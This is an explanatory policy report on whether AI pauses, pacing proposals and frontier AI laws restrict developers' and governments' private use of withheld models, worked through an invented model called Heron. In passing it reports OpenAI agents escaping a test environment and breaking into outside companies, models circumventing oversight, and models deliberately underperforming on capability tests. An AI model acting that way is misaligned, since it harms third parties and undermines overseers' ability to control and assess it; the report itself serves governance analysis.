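# Do AI pauses let governments and laboratories keep using the systems they withhold?

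## How can an AI system be withheld and still be used?

An AI pause, or moratorium, is a temporary halt to developing or deploying artificial intelligence above some level of capability. Most proposals aim at frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Only a few companies can afford to build them, the best known being OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Supporters of a pause want to give safety research and lawmaking time to catch up. Developing a model and deploying it are separate acts, so a rule against one can leave the other legal.

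Whether a model can still be used during a pause depends on whether the rule prohibits training, public release or internal use. If the rule stops training, every finished model stays in use. If it stops public release, the company that built the model can keep running it internally and may share it with a government. Private use ends only if the rule covers use inside the organisations that hold the model.

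A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model, even if its developer refuses to sell access to outsiders. In this report, a withheld system is a trained model that the public cannot get, and private use is any use of it by its developer, by partners the developer has chosen or by a government. A pauser is a company or government that proposes, adopts or falls under a pause and also holds frontier models, which it could keep using.

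### One model's life, with dates

Heron is an invented model. Its developer trains it from 1 February to 30 April 2027, first on text and then on tasks with graded answers. It has 5 trillion parameters (the numbers in the model's file) and is trained on 100 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so training Heron takes about 3 × 10²⁷ operations, or FLOP.

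Throughout May, staff and perhaps some outside assessors test whether Heron can help with cyberattacks or deceives its users. They have to run the model to do this, so a small group is already using it.

On 1 June the developer opens Heron to its whole workforce. This is internal deployment, which means that the organisation that built a model uses it for its own work. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a study from the AI safety group Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) point out that the version staff use may have different safeguards and wider permissions than the one customers eventually get. They also concede that outsiders know very little about how companies handle internal deployment.

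A few banks and a security agency get access in a limited release on 1 August, and the public gets Heron on 1 October. For the four months before the public release, Heron is a withheld system in daily use. This creates an internal–public gap, which is the difference in capability, often stated in months, between the best model in use inside a developer and the best one the public can use. The gap here is at most four months, since a rival could release an equally good model in July. Real developers also blur the stages, for instance by letting staff try a half-trained version. Some models may never get past internal deployment, and Stix and colleagues expect this of a growing number of the most capable systems.

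Now let a government's rule take effect on 15 June 2027, two weeks after Heron's internal deployment.

| Rule in force on 15 June | What it stops | What the developer may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Training halt | The training of Heron's successor | Use Heron for anything, and release it on schedule |
| Compute cap of 10²⁷ FLOP per training run | Any new run as large as Heron's | Use and release Heron; train smaller models |
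| Deployment ban covering outside users only | The August and October releases | Use Heron internally without limit; train its successor |
| Pacing rule: 60-day wait before use in AI research | Use of Heron in AI research until 29 June | Use Heron for all other work from the first day |

A training halt may allow the most private use of these, although it sounds the strictest. The developer can run Heron on the chips that would have trained its successor. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, so the computation that went into training Heron would also produce about 300 trillion tokens of output. The real number would be lower, because chips usually run models less efficiently than they train them, but it would still be an enormous amount of work from a model the rule was supposed to contain. An earlier halt would change less than one might expect, because even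 on 15 March the developer would have kept the latest saved copy of a half-trained Heron.

A compute cap limits the computation used to train or run a model. A cap on training alone would also fail to restrict Heron, because its training run ended in April. Legislators could extend the cap to running models, which would limit how many copies of Heron work at once. This would be the first rule in the table to restrict internal use generally, though customers' use would count toward the cap too.

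Under the deployment ban in the table, by contrast, the internal–public gap grows every month. The ban stops the developer from offering a model to outside users but not from using it internally, though other deployment bans may cover both. By the end of 2027, staff have had Heron for seven months and the public still does not have it. The developer may have finished a better model by then.

Pacing means slowing the growth of frontier capability without halting it. One way to do this is a waiting period, a fixed time after training during which the developer may not use a new model to improve later ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed 60 to 90 days, and the company has adopted 14. On Heron's calendar, a 14-day wait would end on 14 May, halfway through testing, and would not delay the developer. A 60-day wait would delay it by four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would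 delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the proposal in a published model of how AI progress might speed up. In that model, the 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by about four months, and the 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the best model already in service, which is only slightly worse. The exact day counts depend on the assumptions of one forecasting model, but this reason for the small effect is hard to dispute.

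### What private use is for

A developer can use a withheld model to help build its successor. Repeating this with each new model is called recursive self-improvement. Stix and colleagues treat it as the main reason to keep a model internal, because AI researchers are these companies' scarcest and most valuable labour, and the first company to automate their work pulls further ahead.

There is some evidence of the size of the effect, but it all comes from Anthropic describing its own work. According to the company's *When AI builds itself*, its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. In March, about a month before Anthropic publicly revealed Claude Mythos Preview, it polled 130 research staff who had access to the model. The median respondent reported roughly four times the output they would have managed without any AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure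 was somewhat lower. The poll is decent evidence that internal models speed up research. But it compared using the model with using no AI, rather than with using the best model then on public sale, so it is a poor measure of how much Anthropic gained from having the model early.

A developer can also keep a model to itself for commercial or scientific advantage, and sell or publish what the model produces, such as software, a drug candidate, a trading strategy or a proof. Stix and colleagues expect companies to taper off outside access when that is more profitable. But these companies also pay for chips by selling access, so a developer that gives it up needs another source of money. Unlike research on a successor, this use need not advance the frontier, but it can still shift a great deal of wealth to whoever holds the model.

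A government might also use a withheld model for intelligence or war, either by receiving it through a limited release or by building its own. An agency would want early access partly because such models can find software flaws. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that on 7 April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Claude Mythos could find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Defenders can use a list of such flaws to patch them, but until they do, the list is just as useful to attackers. Company heads openly value this kind of work. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which also proposes limits on superintelligence, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman list stronger national security among the benefits AI already provides.

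The same weights serve all these purposes, so it is awkward to forbid just one. Anthropic's 14-day wait covers research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). If an engineer has Heron speed up the software that serves paying customers, the next round of AI experiments also becomes cheaper. Someone has to be close enough to the work to judge whether that was capability research, and has to be told what counts.

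### Permitted use and cheating

Under the deployment ban, Heron's developer could openly run the model day and night to design its successor without breaking any rule. An on-site inspector with access to every log would report full compliance. If the public dislikes this, the remedy is to change the rule.

A developer could violate a training halt by secretly training the successor in a rented data centre under another project's name, and could take the lead while others paused. Preventing this requires detection and a penalty rather than a change to the rule. Anthropic's writing about a coordinated pause is almost entirely about this danger. The company said it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, but warned that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos".

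Better inspection does not prevent permitted uses of a withheld model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes embedded evaluators, outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access inside an AI company, to verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments. They can hold a company only to commitments it has made or that the law imposes. If neither the company nor the law has ruled out using a withheld model internally, the evaluators have no such restriction to verify.

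Some cases fall between the two because the terms are vague. A developer under a training halt might go on tuning Heron with small extra rounds of training and say in good faith that the halt covers only new models. The word "deploy" is also ambiguous. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union and found that in most cases the term could cover more than public or commercial release, but a company with a valuable model would argue for the narrow reading. Such definitions should therefore be settled before a pause begins.

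### The pause debate from 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The signatories, who included Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, did not ask OpenAI to stop using GPT-4. The institute's *Statement* (2026) says the letter "was not heeded". Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. In October 2025 the institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which gathered more than 50,000 signatures, according to the AI Safety Newsletter.

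On 4 June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt frontier AI development if needed. Axios called the company the first frontier laboratory to ask explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. In response, the Internet Governance Project (2026), a policy research group, cited its own research to dispute the idea that self-improving software leads to an all-powerful autonomous system.

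On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Altman said this had forced the company to pause its model training. A week later, employees of the leading laboratories published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi counted 1,224 signatures and noted endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing "automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Their wording had changed since 2023, however, and now referred to automated development, which means AI models doing AI research, mostly inside the laboratories.

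Amodei published his first pacing essay on 12 September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all endorsed the essay's direction within nine hours. They were not endorsing a pause, since Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise the push for pacing was an attempt to capture the regulators.

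On 30 November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and asked instead for laws that include speed limits on self-improvement. In the same essay, he announced the 14-day wait and a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining Anthropic's next model. Landymore (2026) describes the pretraining delay in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. The same day, Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) observed in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they named neither a first limit nor anyone to enforce it.

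Critics responded within two days. Häggström, who had wanted the car stopped at the edge of the canyon, compared Anthropic's offer to slowing from 90 km/h to 85. Lifland (2026) was more polite and more detailed in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, then trying very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. Such a pause would stop a laboratory from using any of its models, including older ones, to build the next one, but it would not, on its own, stop companies from using them to make money or governments from using them to spy.

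## What do the main pause proposals forbid inside laboratories and governments?

Lifland's pause would govern what a laboratory does with the models it already has. Few of the better-known proposals clearly do that. The oldest of them, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked for a six-month halt in training. PauseAI (2024), a protest movement, wants a treaty imposing much the same halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out a stricter treaty. MIRI is a nonprofit known for its view that superintelligence built with today's methods would lead to human extinction. In the US Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September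 2026. The newest proposal is Altman and Brockman's call in November for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability.

The table compares what each proposal would forbid. "No rule" means that the text does not address a use, which is not evidence that its authors wanted that use to continue.

| Proposal | Training | Use of own models in AI research | Other internal use | Government or military use | Models that already exist |
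|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute letter | Stops it above GPT-4's level for at least six months | No rule | No rule | No rule | Stay in use |
| PauseAI treaty | Stops it above GPT-4's level until developers can guarantee safety | Depends on what "deployment" means | Depends on what "deployment" means | No rule | No rule |
| Scher and colleagues' agreement | Stops it above 10²⁴ FLOP; requires approval from 10²² | Stops it where the research itself is off limits | Allows it, with large clusters under inspection | Binds member states to the same training and research limits | Stay in use |
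| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Pauses it from 10²⁵ FLOP; bans it for systems with a "precursor" trait | Bans it for systems with such a trait | Bans it for systems with such a trait | Depends on whether an agency is a "person" | Illegal to possess if they have such a trait |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Stop it above a level not yet agreed | Limit ability, not use | Limit ability, not use | Address laboratories, not governments | Stay in use below the level |

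### What a training halt leaves running

The signatories of the 2023 letter wanted their halt to be public and verifiable, and imposed by governments if the laboratories would not act quickly. The letter has no rule on internal use. However, the signatories wanted laboratories to spend the six months making the best existing systems more accurate, robust and "loyal", among other things, which would require running those systems.

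Nine days later, the institute answered critics in the *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), explaining that the halt would not stop all AI research or the use of systems already on the market. Neither the halt nor this assurance covered a model that had finished training but was not yet on the market. Developers do hold such models. According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, which was seven months before its public release. If a rival had finished a stronger model in early March 2023 without announcing it, the rival could have used that model privately throughout the proposed pause without violating the letter.

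PauseAI would add an international agency, similar to the one that inspects nuclear plants, with two powers of approval. One covers new training runs above a certain size, for which PauseAI suggests a billion parameters. Under its proposal, developers could train a general-purpose system above GPT-4's level only if they can guarantee its safety. A system is above that level if it has more than 10¹² parameters, uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP in training, or is expected to be more capable than GPT-4.

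The agency's other power is to approve deployments once testing has found no dangerous capabilities. The October 2024 version of the proposal does not define deployment, so the agency might be able to stop a developer from using a withheld model at all, or the developer might need permission only before offering the model to customers.

PauseAI also suggests limiting the publication of better training algorithms, because training that needs little compute would eventually make a compute threshold useless. This could backfire by reserving better algorithms for private use. A laboratory that discovered one would have to keep it from the public and smaller rivals, but nothing in the proposal stops the laboratory from using it in its own permitted training runs.

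The companies' own promises are similarly narrow. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders collected three of them in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Meta said it would "stop development" if its technology outpaced its ability to operate it safely, and OpenAI said it would "halt further development". Anthropic promised in 2023 to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". Sanders complains that none of the companies has done anything meaningful to act on its promise. But a company could keep its promise and still use the model that had caused the alarm, because all three promises concern the next model or release.

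### Restricting the research

The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues restricts both the size of training runs and the research that lets smaller runs produce better models. They include the research because a compute cap alone becomes less effective as algorithms improve and a run of a given size produces a better model each year.

Under the size limits, coalition members may not train anything above 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ they need approval and must accept monitoring, and below 10²² they may train freely. The top limit is low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took roughly four times that much computation, and OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-120B took five times as much. The imaginary Heron would take 3,000 times the limit.

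The research restriction matters more for private use. Members would outlaw research that contributes to frontier AI or makes cheating on the agreement easier to hide, whether a person or a model does the work. If Heron's developer used it to design a better training method, the developer would be breaking the law even if it never trained a successor. A waiting period would only postpone that use. Scher and colleagues want the restrictions to be as narrow as possible and point to states' existing restrictions on nuclear and chemical weapons research. Machine learning research will be harder to divide up, because a method that makes a customer-service model cheaper to train may do the same for a frontier model.

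The plan is otherwise meant to permit "continued use of current AI technology", and the first purpose of chip monitoring is to determine whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025. The limit is this low so that a hidden cluster could do only limited training. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them running at half that speed would take about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP and about four years to reach 10²⁴.

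The chip rule would also affect private use. Heron's weights would fill 5 terabytes at one byte per parameter, while sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of memory in total. Anyone who wanted to run Heron at a useful speed would therefore have to do it where inspectors were present. The inspectors would let the use continue if they found it acceptable.

In 2025, Scher and colleagues hoped to stop progress before any system could automate AI research. That has become harder. By May 2026 Anthropic's models were writing most of the company's code, and each month without an agreement adds stronger models to those that members could keep. Scher and colleagues concede that advances in AI could weaken their plan. If governments signed it now, the plan would depend mostly on its research restriction, because the models it allowed people to keep would already be good at the research it forbade.

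### Banning possession

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes furthest, since it would make some models illegal to hold. It has a temporary part and a permanent one. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the temporary part would pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The pause would take effect immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had hired its staff and issued its rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to develop or sell such systems.

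The bill's permanent part bans superintelligence and any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a hostile but careful reading by Del Schlangen, explains that any one of the six traits listed in the bill is enough. No person could develop, possess or fund such a system, or deploy it internally or externally. The first trait is the ability to automate AI research or greatly speed it up. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) gives other traits, including helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, and modifying the system's own functions.

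The ban would end all private use of Heron by its developer. If Heron could greatly speed up AI research, it would be illegal to use it for anything, from building a successor to answering the company's email, or even to keep its weights on a disconnected disk. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and Schlangen points out that the penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

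Schlangen mainly objects that the models now in public use already have these traits. The sponsors' own press release supports this objection by stating that today's models can automate research and hack into computers. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, added outside evidence in November 2026 when it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, which is compatible with Schlangen's reading. The bill would still allow a tumour-detection program, but probably not the leading chatbots, unless a court read "automate" narrowly.

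A ban on possession is the only rule in the table that leaves a developer with nothing to use, which is a real advantage. The serious drawback is that it also takes the same models away from everyone else, including people who use them to find bugs or write software.

The sponsors' plans are less clear about how a company would give up a banned system it already has. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, would have the new department supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of superintelligence. Removing a capability means retraining the model and then running it to check that the capability is gone. Somebody would have to hold the model during that work, possibly for months, and would need clear permission to do so.

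Models with none of the six traits would face lighter rules, which could allow private use. According to Roll Call, the bill would require companies to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. A chartered company could then build a model with permission and use it internally while waiting for approval to release it. The new department could write rules to close this gap.

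The definition of superintelligence also varies. The sponsors' early summary defines it as systems that match or exceed human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". Stan describes the bill's test as beating human performance in most of them. A 2026 frontier model might already meet the first definition, but it would be easier to argue that it doesn't meet the second.

None of this is close to becoming law. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), which carries the Associated Press report on the bill, described it as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" targeting only recursive self-improvement, which he thought some Republicans might support. If that bill also dropped the ban on possession, it would closely resemble Lifland's pause.

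### Governments as users

Governments appear in the 2023 letter and in PauseAI's proposal mainly as enforcers. Neither text has a rule about an army or an intelligence service running a frontier model. The Future of Life Institute treats weapons as a separate subject. In its FAQs, it lists weaponisation among other harms and notes its support for arms control on autonomous weapons at the United Nations. PauseAI insists that no single company or country should control a superintelligence, but that principle would not stop a ministry from using a model that exists today.

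It is unclear from the sponsors' summary whether the American bill would bind US federal agencies. The summary applies the ban to any "person or entity" and does not mention the military. In US law, "person" normally excludes the federal government unless Congress indicates otherwise, a presumption the Supreme Court applied to the Postal Service in *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019). A government lawyer seeking to keep a banned model would therefore look first at the bill's definitions. An explicit statement that the ban does or does not cover federal agencies would settle the question.

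It would be odd to leave this omission to the courts. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in the week the bill was introduced that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call. An administration with that view would have little reason to read a vague ban as applying to itself.

MIRI's agreement deals with states directly, because they would be the parties to it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. They want a coalition led by the United States and China, in which each can check for itself that the other has no secret project to advance AI. Defence ministries, like companies, could not train large models or do restricted research. But the agreement is designed mainly to stop states from building new systems. An agency that already had a strong model when the agreement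 came into force could keep using it under the general permission for existing AI, provided that inspectors accepted the use.

### Capping capability

Altman and Brockman would limit how capable a model may be, regardless of the resources used to train it. Their reason, quoted in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), is that even a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Laboratories would agree on a limit and have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing it. They could raise the limit as confidence in safety grew and people became more capable. Landymore quotes Altman and Brockman as calling it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", so they intend the limit to rise.

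Unlike a deployment ban, such a limit would stop a laboratory from secretly building a model far above it. The laboratory could still use its best permitted model for any purpose, including developing the safeguards that would justify a higher limit. The companies already at the limit would therefore be best placed to argue for raising it.

Altman wants to limit "how smart superintelligence can get relative to people", but his statement does not specify whether those people have AI assistance. A programmer with an AI assistant can do more than one without. If assisted people set the standard, each new model raises the limit for the next, and employees with access to a withheld model would be the most capable people of all. If unassisted people set it, the limit moves very slowly.

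The proposal also needs a way to measure capability. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a text of N tokens and gives each actual next token a probability p. Its perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p), and a lower value means better prediction. A perplexity of 8 corresponds, on average, to a choice among eight equally likely tokens.

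Perplexity has an advantage over FLOP because it measures the finished model. If a better algorithm gets the same result from a tenth of the computation, a perplexity limit catches the improvement that a compute cap would miss. Perplexity also falls fairly predictably as computation increases. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that ten times the computation cuts the logarithm of perplexity by about 11%, which would lower a model's perplexity from 7.4 to about 6.

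A perplexity limit would leave a large gap, though, because much of a model's usefulness comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good grade. This can make the model far better at programming without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A laboratory that had reached the perplexity limit could therefore use its remaining chips for reinforcement learning without breaking the rules.

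The gap is widest for private use. Reinforcement learning improves most of the skills that make a model useful for AI research, such as running experiments and fixing code over many hours, so a perplexity limit could leave those skills nearly uncapped. Kaplan's reply weakens the case for using perplexity as the measure, but not the case for a capability limit. Tests on long research tasks would be a better measure if developers could not train for them or make their models underperform on purpose.

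### One authorised developer

Some plans would allow only a single body to develop frontier AI, and are intended to let that body keep using it. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed one called the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can. Member states would fund one highly secure institution to develop advanced AI and would impose a moratorium on all other advanced development. Companies could still build narrow systems for particular jobs. The proposal does not cover whether states would agree to this or what laws would enforce it.

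*A Narrow Path* (2024), which Miotti wrote with three co-authors, puts the joint laboratory at a later stage. Governments would first prevent superintelligence for 20 years, then set up international institutions, including a commission to oversee the limits and a shared research laboratory called GUARD. Miotti also founded the campaign group ControlAI, whose more recent *UK ASI Draft Bill* would prohibit the development of superintelligence in Britain and restrict its precursors, as a first step towards an international agreement.

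Member states would control a consortium, but that doesn't settle how they would vote. Scher and colleagues faced a similar choice for the council that would run their own agreement, and they gave the first seats to the United States and China because those two have the power to make it work. If MAGIC did the same, two governments would control the only frontier model in the world. With one vote per country, the states that had paid for most of the chips could be outvoted, so they might not join.

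MAGIC's members would share the benefits "equitably", which could mean very different things. If every country joined, sharing by population would give India and China about a sixth each and the United States about 4%. Sharing by the size of their economies would give the United States about a quarter and India around 4%. Countries that stayed out would have no claim under either formula, though their developers would be under pressure to stop.

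It would also matter what a consortium gave its members. It could give them finished products such as drug designs, let their scientists query the model, or hand over the weights. Members with the weights could use the model for anything, including spying, and the monopoly would end. If they received only products or answers, they would depend on the staff who ran the model and on the country that hosted the computers. Those staff would themselves have a withheld system, with fewer outside models to compare it with than any company's staff have now.

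The main argument for a single project is that it ends the race, since a developer with no rivals can take its time. Scher and colleagues consider a joint global project and reject it. They think nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence with human values, and that an international body would not know either. If they are right, a consortium that pushed ahead would be as dangerous as a company. The case for MAGIC is stronger if the danger comes mainly from haste and competition. Even then, its members would need a rule for what their own laboratory may do with a model they have not yet agreed is safe.

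## Do laws and pending bills reach systems that are never released?

The frontier AI laws in the European Union, California and New York mostly require a developer to assess a new model's risks, write down how it will manage them and report some of the results. None of them requires a laboratory to get permission before its own staff start using the model. How far these duties apply to a model that never leaves the company depends on the event that triggers them.

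Legislators have tied developers' duties to four events: training a model with more than a set amount of computation, using it internally, placing it on the market, and deploying it. "Placing on the market" is the European term for first supplying a model commercially, and the American state laws define deployment as giving a third party access. A model kept entirely in-house clearly triggers only the duties tied to training and internal use.

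*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares these laws as they stood in January 2026. The table applies the rules to the invented model Heron, but this time the developer cancels the August and October releases and keeps Heron for its staff.

| Event | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training starts on 1 February | Developer notifies the European Commission, if the Act covers a model it does not plan to sell | Developer must have a published safety framework | Same as California, plus registration with the state |
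| Staff start using Heron on 1 June | Duties apply if this counts as placing Heron on the market | Developer reviews its risk assessments if the use is "extensive", and sends the state regular summaries | Same as California |
| Heron causes a serious incident | Report to the EU's AI Office, if the Act covers Heron | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Report within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in immediate danger |
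| Release to customers (cancelled) | Detailed model report | Public transparency report | Public transparency report |

### Heron in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, applies to anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Training Heron takes 30 times that many, so its developer has duties under the law from the first day of training. The heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which any company able to build Heron probably has.

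Such a developer must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, because a model helped make a weapon, committed a serious crime without supervision or escaped control. The framework must cover internal use, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its assessments of the risk from internal use.

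This duty applies to Heron more clearly than any other in the law. Even so, the state might not learn of Heron until the end of August, three months after the whole workforce began using it, and it would get a summary without the underlying test results.

The definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out much of what makes private use valuable. If the developer used Heron to trade shares or design a drug, it would have nothing to report unless it thought the work could lead to one of the listed kinds of disaster. The same is true of using Heron to build its successor, although the risk of losing control of the model is harder to dismiss in that case. SB 53 is a safety law and has no rule about who profits from a withheld model.

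Because Heron never goes to a third party, its developer doesn't have to publish the transparency report that accompanies a new model. A limited release would normally require one, but SB 53's definition of "deploy" excludes giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model. A developer that let two banks "evaluate" Heron for six months could argue that it had not deployed it.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, and its provisions on internal use are nearly identical to California's. It also creates a register of large developers, who must file a statement with an office in the Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and renew it every two years. RAISE lacks California's protection for whistleblowers and covers only models developed, deployed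 or operated at least partly in New York. Illinois has since passed a broadly similar law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank comparison of the three states, classes all three laws as rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### Heron in Europe

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and systems, and an unreleased Heron could be covered by neither. A system is a model together with the tools and interface through which people use it. The Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to companies that place a model on the EU market. Its rules for systems also cover a system that a company puts into service "for own use" in the EU.

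The relevant duties for Heron are those the Act places on models. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and Heron's took 300 times that. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, secure the weights and report serious incidents. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold.

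Kwon and Casper, drawing on a legal analysis by Pistillo, argue that internal use can trigger these duties. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. To make Heron useful, its developer would have to do roughly that by connecting the model to the company's code and tools. On this reading, the duties apply from 1 June.

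But the same recital exempts a provider's own model when the provider uses it for "purely internal processes" that do not affect people's rights and are not essential to a product or service for outsiders. Heron's developer would argue that research on a future model qualifies. A regulator could reply that the future model will be a product, so the research is essential to it. I am not confident that either side would prevail, and a rule this central should be clearer.

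The Act covers a developer's own use of a system in the Union. A developer that kept Heron and Heron's output away from its European offices would therefore also have a good case that the Act did not apply.

The Act's research exemptions would probably help the developer less. One covers systems built and used solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think it applies to systems like models that safety researchers build to study, but that speeding up work on the next commercial model is product development. Another exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market or into service. It would cover the tests in May but not the work staff do with Heron from June.

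The code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the Act, has a similar problem. Signatories promise to manage systemic risk "along the entire model lifecycle", including before release, but they must give regulators the detailed report on a model's capabilities and test results only when they place it on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that if a model stayed internal, regulators would mainly see a high-level description of the company's safety processes. This is hard to reconcile with their reading of recital 97, because if using Heron internally places it on the market, the detailed report is due as well. The Commission could settle the matter by issuing guidance on that recital.

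Even if the Act did apply, the Commission's clearest powers would be of little use against Heron. The Commission can restrict a model's availability on the market or make the provider withdraw or recall it, but Heron is not on sale. The Commission can also ask a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, and that power might extend to limiting internal use.

### Why internal use escapes oversight

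Kwon and Casper sort the weaknesses into three gaps: unclear scope, assessments that go out of date, and regulators' lack of information.

The best example of unclear scope is the word "extensively". SB 53 and RAISE both require a developer to review its risk assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. Six researchers might run thousands of copies of Heron around the clock in May. That would be a small trial by number of users, but Heron could do more work for them than it does for the entire staff in June. Stix and colleagues thought "deploy" could be read broadly in most legal texts, but that reading isn't available in California or New York, because both statutes define the word by third-party access.

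A numerical limit, for instance on the computation a developer may spend running a model before the review, would close much of this gap. California can still offer guidance. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) stresses that how the state implements SB 53 will matter in the rest of the country and abroad.

Assessments of an internal model go out of date because its developer can keep changing it without issuing fixed release versions. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that its developer assesses in January, then tunes every day through February while connecting it to more tools. By March it may be far more capable. The developer would not have had to disclose anything, because it sets its own criteria for a substantial change and can call each step minor. The European code lists some events that should prompt an update, such as new tools or more computation for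 running the model, but the provider still judges whether they undermine its earlier safety case. Reporting more often than every three months would help only a little. An outsider would have to set the criteria, or at least check how the company applied them.

Kwon and Casper turn to the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act to address the lack of information. The bill, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and weights. But the department would need to know which developers to ask. The bill also bans developers from deploying a model without complying, but this ban applies only when the model leaves the developer's custody. A company could therefore run a powerful internal model for years in breach of its duty to take part, and nobody outside would know unless an employee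 spoke up.

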